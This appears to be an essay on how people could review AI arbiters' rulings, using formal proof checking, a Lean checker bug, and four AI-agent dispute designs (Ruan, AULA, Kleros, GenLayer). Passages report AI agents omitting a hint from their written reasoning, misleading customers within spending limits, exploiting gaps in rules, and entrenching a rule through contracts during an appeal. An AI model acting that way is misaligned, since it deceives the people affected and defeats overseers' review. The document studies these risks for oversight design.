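Mathematicians already accept some machine reasoning that no person could follow in full. They write the proof in a language such as Lean, which is precise enough for a computer to check. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules, regardless of who wrote the proof or why.

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which its Claude models had written in 11 days. It is 13 million lines long. The human proof is about 130 pages long, according to Science News' *Math long resisted a digital disruption. AI is poised to change that*, so the machine version has about 100,000 lines for each page of the human one, partly because it includes proofs of results that the human version assumes. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University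 laboratory that built the project's platform, describes the work as a tree of statements linked by checked proofs, which people and AI agents could work on in parallel.

Readers can skip all of this if they understand the theorem that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's technical report, the team set this elementary statement as the target on the first day. A reader has to confirm that the Lean version, which is a few lines long, means the same thing, and the kernel then checks the proof.

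The company Axiom Math followed in October with a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of a large family of symmetries. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), some 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which ran to about 15,000 pages, and dozens of AI agents turned it into 43.1 million lines in 24 days. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they found a flaw in one published argument and had to use a different one. This theorem is harder to accept on sight than Fermat's because a reader also has to trust the definitions of several complicated families of groups.

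The checking program can be wrong too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed a few lines that Lean accepted as a proof of the theorem because of a bug in all stable versions up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers have fixed the bug, and repairing one small checker is much easier than rereading 13 million lines. Anyone can rerun a real proof on the corrected program.

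A person can also check a proof without understanding it. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a project to formalise the same theorem, compiled and checked the Claude proof himself. He said that we learn nothing about mathematics from it, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Knowing that a theorem is true may be enough for a mathematician, but someone who loses a case usually wants to know why.

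### Which parts of a ruling a program could check

A ruling mixes steps that follow from fixed rules with steps that call for judgement. A program could check the first sort, provided that someone had written the rules in a formal language:

| Part of the ruling | A program could check | People would have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | The source exists and the quotation matches | Whether the ruling left out important cases |
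| A 90-day deadline | How many days passed | Whether a contract may impose the deadline |
| Refusal to pay a builder | The result follows from the rule and the stated facts | Whether the owner knowingly accepted the work |
| The fly-beneath rule | It doesn't contradict other formal rules | Whether people on the ground should put up with it |

This would make long rulings easier to review. If an arbiter's argument has 300 steps but depends on only 12 disputed premises, a program could confirm that the conclusion follows from the premises, and the council could spend its time on the 12. The program would have caught the calculation errors that arbitrators can now correct only on request, but it would not have settled the Quebec dispute, because both sides could do the arithmetic and disagreed about whether the limit of 90 was valid.

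The translation into formal language is the riskiest part. An arbiter could define "occupied airspace" so that it covers aircraft but not bedrooms, then correctly prove that the lower lane disturbs nobody. People would have to read the definitions at least as carefully as the premises. A second AI could help by looking for ordinary situations that the definitions treat strangely, such as a house with someone asleep inside.

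Even with good definitions, a correct proof settles less in law than in mathematics. Once Fermat's theorem has a valid proof, nobody needs to ask whether it ought to be true. But the fly-beneath rule could follow from existing property law and still be a bad rule, in which case the proof would only show that the existing law needs changing.

### Too many rulings, too many steps or unfamiliar concepts

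A council may fail to catch a bad precedent because there are too many rulings to read, because the reasoning in each is too long, or because the reasoning uses concepts that its members don't have. Researchers could help identify the problem by planting errors in rulings and counting how many the reviewers find. If reviewers find 10 per cent of the errors in an hour and 50 per cent in a day, they need more time. If they find 5 per cent however long they take, more time won't help, and they may need different expertise.

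When there are too many rulings to review, sampling, grouping similar cases and limiting which rulings become precedent all reduce what people have to read. The sampling formulas show how much harm gets through in the meantime. A tool like the default-judgment assistant also helps, but a 26 per cent saving in time lets the same staff review only about 35 per cent more cases. That is valuable in Los Angeles, but it would make almost no difference if machine arbiters issued ten times as many rulings as before.

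To review long reasoning, people need cross-examination, prover-estimator debate or a computer-checked argument, which let them examine a small part and rely on a procedure for the rest. They can't use these methods to choose which rulings deserve attention, so a council facing a million rulings a day would use them only on the precedents it had already selected.

Neither group of remedies helps much when the reasoning uses concepts that people lack. A debate has to end with a statement that the judge can assess, and a checked proof has to begin with premises that the reader understands. Suppose an arbiter allocates airspace using a measure derived from 50 million flights. The measure predicts collisions very well, but it doesn't correspond to speed, distance, noise or anything else that people have a word for. If a critic objected that the measure treats some neighbourhoods unfairly, and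 the arbiter replied that the critic had misunderstood it, the judge would have no way to tell which of them was right.

Sometimes people can learn the concept. Patent judges learn enough engineering to decide technical cases, and the law students needed only 80 minutes of training to review debt claims. A council could also ignore the measure and check its effects, including how many collisions it prevents and which streets get the extra flights. The council would learn a lot about the harms it thought to check for, but it might miss others.

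If that isn't enough, the council could refuse to approve as precedent any rule that its members can't state and apply to new cases themselves. The arbiter would then have to offer a simpler rule based on height and distance. That rule would probably allow a few more collisions, and the council would have to decide how many more to accept in exchange for a rule that people can argue about.

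## Proposals for settling disputes between AI agents

People could also write such a rule before any dispute arises. Two architectures published in 2026 and two blockchain services combine rules written in advance with rulings made afterwards. The four systems involve people at very different points, and in one of them an appeal can go from start to finish without any person seeing it.

### A human panel with 72 hours to decide

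An AI agent today often plans a job, carries it out and judges the result by itself. In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, Ruan (2026) proposes splitting these tasks among three branches. Agents in the first branch break a job into steps and agree on a contract. Agents in the second carry out the steps and may do only what the contract lists. People govern the third branch, adjudication, which checks the work. A charter written by a committee of stakeholders, ethicists and lawyers governs all three branches and overrides anything the agents agree among themselves. Every agent also has a human owner, who can lose a deposit or the right to deploy agents if the agent breaks the rules.

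The adjudication branch records each agent's written reasoning, its use of data and its transactions. Secure hardware signs the records, which are stored on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter. Ruan goes too far in saying that a reviewer can therefore see exactly why an agent acted, because a signature proves only that the agent wrote the reasoning. The model in Anthropic's hint experiment would have produced authentic records that left out the hint.

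Ruan illustrates the design with an invented case. A bank's agents are settling a batch of international payments, and one holds back €340,000 meant for a Brazilian commodity trader. The bank's rule is to hold any payment to a company that has had bad press in the past 36 months, and the agent has found an article from March 2023. The trader's lawyers object that the company has since fixed the problem. The case goes to a panel made up of one of the bank's compliance officers, a neutral examiner and a specialist authorised by Singapore's financial regulator. The panel has 72 hours to decide. It finds that the agent applied the rule correctly but the rule is too strict. It releases the payment and recommends an exception, which the bank adopts for future payments after a 48-hour review.

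The panel's ruling goes into a searchable registry, and later panels "may retrieve" it. The ruling is therefore persuasive at most, and Ruan leaves open when a ruling should become precedent. Who may bring a case is also unsettled. Like C, who lives under the drones' flight path, the trader was harmed by somebody else's agent, but the bank's own staff had to start the procedure. A delivery company might not start one for C.

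More seriously, AI can block the panel's reform, because three AI bodies must clear an amendment before it reaches the human board that signs it. One of them confirms that the proposal rests on a clear record rather than on "interpretive discretion alone". A panel that rejected the fly-beneath rule because people deserve quiet bedrooms would be using that kind of discretion.

The board consists of insiders from the NetX Foundation, which employs Ruan and is developing the system. Ruan admits that its members could have too much to review, come to depend on the AI bodies they supervise, or favour the foundation's interests. The suggested remedies include adding outside members and leaving routine amendments to AI committees, with a human veto only over core safety rules. Leaving routine amendments to the committees would save the board time, but a rule about drone heights would probably count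 as routine, so humans could not veto it.

Related proposals also keep people at the highest level of review. *Governance by Design* (2026) calls for an appeals pathway, a registry of precedents and a human panel for escalated cases. *AgentCity* (2026) requires human adjudicators to put down a deposit and bars them from overruling agents in a job where one of their own agents is working.

### The case for writing rules instead of hearing appeals

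The best argument against relying on appeals is that they are slow. Ruan's panel is fast, but drones making 10,000 low flights a day under a bad rule would make 30,000 before it decided. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, point out that courts answer questions about agents slowly and only after the event. They cite Robodebt, an Australian scheme in which software wrongly claimed debts from people on welfare. A royal commission reported on it in 2023, years after the first demands went out.

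They also draw on the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 about machines that act so quickly and irrevocably that nobody can intervene in time, so the people who build such a machine have to give it the right purpose at the start. A court could later award C money, but it couldn't give back the lost sleep or undo a crash. On this view, people should spend their limited hours writing rules that software can apply before every act.

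Blycha and colleagues call their design the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). It works in four steps:

1. An independent registry links each agent to a person or company responsible for it.
2. The responsible person approves clauses that limit what the agent may do, such as how much it may spend and with whom it may deal.
3. Before each act, a separate program compares the act with the clauses.
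4. The program allows the act, refuses it, refers it to the responsible person or forwards it to another control system, for example one that two companies have agreed to use.

Blycha and colleagues compare the responsible person to an investor who sets in advance the prices at which to buy and sell shares. The investor isn't present for each trade but has still decided it.

Rules are easier to change when they are kept outside the model. Blycha and colleagues cite a study in which Kereopa-Yorke and Praino put a layer of fixed rules around four leading models that were advising on public services. The layer improved every model, over about 12,600 answers in total, and the researchers adapted it from one Australian state to another by changing a configuration file. Giving advice is different from settling disputes, but a council could change a rule in such a layer without retraining the model.

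### Cases the clauses don't cover

Nobody can foresee every case, and Blycha and colleagues accept that their clauses leave unconstrained anything the drafter forgot. They use Kolt's example of an agent that runs an online shop profitably by dubious means. Such an agent could mislead customers about prices while staying within its spending limit and dealing only with approved companies. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has observed that a system will often push whatever its goal leaves out to an extreme. If the clauses limit a drone's speed and weight but not its height over houses, and flying low saves battery, the drone will fly as low as it can.

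A drafter could use a broader clause, such as "do not disturb residents unreasonably". AULA allows for this by having an AI evaluator judge whether an act meets the standard. The evaluator is then an AI adjudicator that decides cases before the flight instead of after it, and its decisions about what is unreasonable will become de facto precedent. Lawyers give such phrases meaning through decided cases, which *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes as examples that together form a general way of reading the law. The evaluator's decision on whether a drone outside a bedroom at eleven at night is unreasonable, for example, would still need review.

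When the clauses don't settle a question, the program can refer it to the responsible person. Blycha and colleagues expect that people who receive too many referrals will start approving them by reflex. AULA therefore limits the number of referrals and records who approves each act. Blycha and colleagues admit that recording the name makes a careless approval traceable but doesn't prevent it. There is also a conflict of interest, because the person responsible for B's drones works for B. If the drones harm an outsider such as C, and no contract covers the harm, the outsider has to seek a remedy in the ordinary courts.

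Rules written in advance would still prevent many disputes, and they make the most sense for harms that people can already name. Public authorities could write some of them. AULA's checks can include legislation, so a town that set a minimum flight height over houses could stop every registered drone from flying lower. But the town would first have to know that low flights were a problem, and complaints and appeals are one way to find out.

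### Letting refusals spread but not permissions

Blycha and colleagues also expect to give AULA a form of precedent by adding a program that learns from the responsible person's past decisions. It could refuse an act on its own if the person would have refused it, but it could never approve one. If the person kept approving the same kind of act, the program could propose a new clause, and the person would decide once whether to adopt it.

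A council could apply this idea to machine arbiters. Rulings that restrict what agents may do to outsiders could guide later cases immediately, while rulings that permit something new would need approval first. The fly-beneath ruling let drones into airspace they had not used before, so it would have settled the dispute between A and B but would not have applied on other streets until it was approved.

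This works well where a wrong permission does more harm than a wrong refusal, but a wrong refusal may do more harm when, for example, a drone is carrying insulin. Blycha and colleagues note that a wrongful refusal can also put the agent's owner in breach of contract, so they would limit how far the program can restrict an agent.

### Kleros: appeals to more people

Kleros, a blockchain service that has operated since 2018, uses human jurors and has resolved more than 2,000 disputes, according to its own announcement. Jurors stay anonymous and deposit tokens, a kind of digital currency, for a chance to serve. A larger deposit makes them more likely to be drawn. Jurors who vote with the eventual majority share the fees, and those who vote against it can lose part of their deposit.

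A Kleros case often starts with three jurors. Each appeal roughly doubles the panel, to seven, 15, 31 and so on, according to George's *Parameterization for Kleros courts*. After enough appeals, the case moves from a specialised court to a broader one, and finally to the General Court. Once a panel there has at least 511 jurors, nobody can appeal. A case that began in the General Court with three jurors would reach that point after seven appeals, which would add about 100 days at 14.5 days each. George also describes a plan to replace the last panel with a vote of all participants, who would say whether the system should split in two if their side lost.

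Before a Kleros appeal goes ahead, the side that lost the last vote typically has to raise two to three times the next panel's fees, and the side that won has to raise 1.5 to two times. Kleros lets anyone contribute and rewards those who backed the eventual winner. This could help C a great deal, because a stranger who thinks C will win has a reason to pay for the appeal.

The rewards also encourage jurors to predict one another's votes. In one of the busier courts, 92 per cent of first-round votes and 78 per cent of second-round votes matched the final outcome. Those figures measure agreement, so they do not show whether the jurors were right. Past rulings are presumably a good guide to how other jurors will vote, so jurors have a financial reason to follow precedent even if no rule requires it.

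### GenLayer: appeals to more machines

GenLayer works in a similar way, but its jurors, called validators, are computers running AI models. They stake tokens for the right to vote. GenLayer's *Optimistic Consensus Mechanism* describes a first panel of five validators, drawn at random. One proposes a result and the others vote on whether to accept it.

GenLayer's *Appeals Process* describes a system in which anyone can post a bond and appeal a result for a limited time. New validators join the panel and first decide whether to reopen the case. If they reopen it, a new leader proposes a result and the enlarged panel votes on it. The number of validators doubles with each further appeal until a majority agrees or every validator has taken part. The result is then permanent. People write the contract and the criteria for comparing answers, but no person hears the appeal.

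GenLayer bases this on Condorcet's jury theorem, an 18th-century result about majority votes. When jurors' mistakes are independent, a larger panel is more likely to be right if each juror is right more than half the time, and less likely if each is wrong more than half the time. The table shows how often a majority is right for panels drawn at random from a large pool, with two possible answers.

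| Share of the pool that has the right answer | Panel of 3 | Panel of 7 | Panel of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78% | 87% | 95% |
| 55% | 57% | 61% | 65% |
| 45% | 43% | 39% | 35% |
| 30% | 22% | 13% | 5% |

A larger panel therefore corrects for an unlucky draw, but if most of the pool shares a mistake, it is also more likely to repeat that mistake. George similarly notes that once a panel of people is beyond a certain size, another panel from the same pool is unlikely to reach a different result.

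AI models are especially likely to share mistakes. GPT-4.1 misapplied Wyoming's rule in every run of the car-accident experiment, so an appeal from five copies of it to 500 would have unanimously upheld the mistake, which would have looked like strong support for it. GenLayer tries to avoid this by using diverse models, which should help, though models from different companies shared a mistake in the same experiment. Validators who earn money by agreeing may also settle on the same few models.

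Human panels could develop the same weakness. Kyriakides, Manolova and Zacharopoulos (2026), in *Decentralised Justice*, present Kleros as a human-centred complement to judicial AI, though not a substitute for courts. But Kleros has no direct way to check that jurors have read the evidence, and George doubts that it would clearly be a problem if some jurors gave the evidence to an AI. If most jurors asked the same chatbot, even an appeal to 511 people would add little independent judgment.

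An appeal is more useful if it goes to a different kind of reviewer. Kleros already lets a contract use its jurors for the first decision and send appeals elsewhere. Two companies could have AI validators decide their agents' disputes first and a human council hear the final appeal.

### The airspace dispute under each design

Suppose A's and B's agents take their dispute over low airspace to each system, and it produces the fly-beneath rule.

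| Design | When a person first sees the rule | What people can change | Agents that relied on the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan's panel | After someone contests the AI's decision | The result, and the rule if the amendment passes the AI checks | Past results stand, and the new rule covers later jobs |
| AULA | Before the first flight, if the drafter thinks of it | The clauses for their own agents, and shared clauses if the other side agrees | The record shows which rule applied to each flight |
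| Kleros | At the first vote | The result, and the court's written policy if token holders agree | Closed cases stay closed |
| GenLayer | Possibly never | The criteria in later contracts | Final results are irreversible |

AULA could involve a person earliest, but that person represents A or B and may not consider C. Jurors in Kleros would see the dispute soon afterwards, but they would decide only that case. Ruan's panel comes later and has the best chance of noticing that the rule itself is wrong, because it can recommend a change.

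C could appeal in Kleros or GenLayer without having been a party, which American courts would not allow. But one Kleros court leaves only two days and six hours for appeals, and C might not hear about the ruling until the drones arrived.

### What happens to agents that relied on the old rule

Suppose C's appeal reaches a human council, which overturns the fly-beneath rule after arbiters have followed it 5,000 times. The council could apply the new rule only to future flights, or it could also reopen the 5,000 rulings.

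The new rule could apply to future flights quickly, because AULA treats an overruled decision as an update and a registered drone would use the new rule at its next check. But most official registers of legislation don't yet notify software when the law changes, so somebody would have to build that link. AULA also records which version of the law the program applied to each act. The council could therefore see that B's drones followed the rules in force in March, even if those rules changed in June, and could find every flight that depended on the old rules.

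Reopening the rulings would be harder on people who had relied on them. If B's company signs 200 delivery contracts a day at prices that assume the lower lane, 6,000 contracts will depend on the rule after a 30-day appeal. Cancelling them would hurt customers who had never heard of C. But if the council changes the rule only for future cases, C gets nothing for the nights already lost and has less reason to appeal. The council could compromise by compensating C and anyone else who had complained before the decision.

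Agents probably need less protection than people, because a drone can plan a new route in seconds. The council should mainly protect money that people have already spent in good faith, such as on landing pads. It should also disregard any reliance on the rule that begins after the appeal is public. Otherwise, B's agent could sign thousands of contracts during the appeal to make the rule too expensive to overturn.

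Making precedent form more slowly would also limit the problem. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* mentions *jurisprudence constante*, a doctrine under which courts become bound only after a long series of similar decisions. This gives people time to object before others rely on a rule. But a single model could produce the whole series in an afternoon, so the council would have to require that the decisions come from several different adjudicators or span a minimum number of months.

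A final result in GenLayer can't be reopened, so the parties would need to provide for refunds in their contract. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends naming arbitrators and cancellation periods for high-value commitments, so that people can undo a bad agreement, "though only at human speed". A remedy that takes a month may be acceptable for a large contract but is useless for a ten-minute flight.

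For flights, the council could let past rulings stand and use a levy to compensate the people underneath. If 300,000 low flights in a month caused 10,000 people $200 of harm each, the levy would have to be almost $7 a flight. A company that had to pay this from the first day might never have wanted the lower lane.
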